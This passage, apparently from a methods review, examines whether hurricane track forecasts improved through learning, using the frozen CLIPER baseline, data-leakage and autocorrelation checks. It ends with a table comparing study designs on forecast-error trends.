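| 24 hours | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 48 hours | 2.3% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| 72 hours | 2.5% | 1.9% | 3.5% |

All the straight-line fits were significant at the 5% level in an ordinary F-test, which assumes independent errors. McAdie and Lawrence published yearly figures that can be used to check that assumption. With every year weighted equally, the fitted ratio of the official 48-hour error to CLIPER's falls from 1.20 in 1970 to 0.78 in 1998 (t = −4.8). The residuals have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.12, so there is no sign that positive autocorrelation exaggerated the trend.

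McAdie and Lawrence ran CLIPER on storm positions that the centre had corrected afterwards, so its starting positions were more accurate than those the forecasters had. This leak makes CLIPER look too accurate and helps to explain why it beat the official 24-hour forecasts in every year but one. It affects the trend less because CLIPER had corrected positions throughout. The forecasters' own estimates of a storm's position improved by about 2% a year, but an earlier analysis by Neumann had found that even perfect starting positions would reduce the forecast error by only 6% at 24 hours and 1% at 72 hours.

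The hurricane forecasts did improve, but this is weak evidence of learning from a growing record. A learning curve normally flattens, whereas the hurricane forecast errors fell faster toward the end. Better computer models and satellite data are a more likely explanation than 29 more years of storms. Comparison with CLIPER can rule out easier storms as the whole cause, but it can't separate the effect of new methods from that of new cases.

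The errors have continued to fall since then. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, put the reduction in Atlantic track errors at 24 to 72 hours at about 75% over the past couple of decades. They still use a version of CLIPER to judge how hard each season was, and it changes the interpretation of two results from 2025:

- In the eastern Pacific, track errors were 15–30% below the average of the previous five years and set several records. CLIPER's errors were also 5–15% below average at most forecast lengths, so easier storms probably account for part of the record.
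- In the Atlantic, errors in forecasts of storm strength 60 to 120 hours ahead were 40–50% above average. The errors of the equivalent simple model for strength were up to 90% above average, so the forecasters had done well in a very difficult season.

CLIPER is a weaker control at longer lead times. Between 1990 and 2009, its errors explained 67% of the yearly variation in official track errors at 24 hours, but only 23% at 120 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues consider it suitable for a season or longer, but less useful for a single storm. The current version also uses Atlantic storms up to 2004, so for a series that begins in 1970, the control is no longer strictly fixed in advance.

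The definition of a case also has to stay the same. The charts in the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* run from 1970 to 2025, but the centre has no digital forecasts from before 1989 for weak systems that never developed into storms, so it leaves weak systems out of any series that starts earlier. Small samples are another problem. *Trends in Track Forecasting for Tropical Cyclones Threatening the United States, 1970-2001* found mixed trends in the few forecasts of where and when storms would reach land, even though Atlantic forecasts as a whole had improved significantly. It proposes studying every storm that led to a coastal watch or warning, which gives a much larger sample.

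In 2025, the centre used AI-based models in its operations for the first time. The average of Google DeepMind's ensemble of forecasts was slightly more accurate than the official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. One season can't show whether such a model improves as it learns from more storms.

### How the designs compare

| Study | Timing of outcomes | Test for a trend | Comparison on the same cases | Result |
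|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Data accumulation and software effort prediction* | Projects added in time order | Compared models, not years | Growing set, five-project window and managers' estimates | Window did best, on 16 projects |
| Lokan and Mendes | Maturity rule | Compared models, not years | Growing and moving windows | Large windows helped one organisation, none helped three others |
| Amasaki | Maturity rule | Compared models, not years | Growing and moving windows | Benefit depended on the method |
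| Finlay and colleagues | Broken, as each build entered training before its prediction | Analysis of variance, uncorrected for autocorrelation | Ten training orders of equal size | Date order best, by a small margin |
| Rieg | Plans made before the sales | Mann–Kendall | Errors scaled by average sales | No general improvement |
| Bracher and colleagues | Forecasts made in real time | Plot only | Benchmark rules fixed in advance | No visible improvement |
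| McAdie and Lawrence | Forecasts made in real time | F-test, uncorrected, but residuals show no positive autocorrelation | Frozen model (CLIPER) | Error fell by 1.0–1.9% a year after adjustment |
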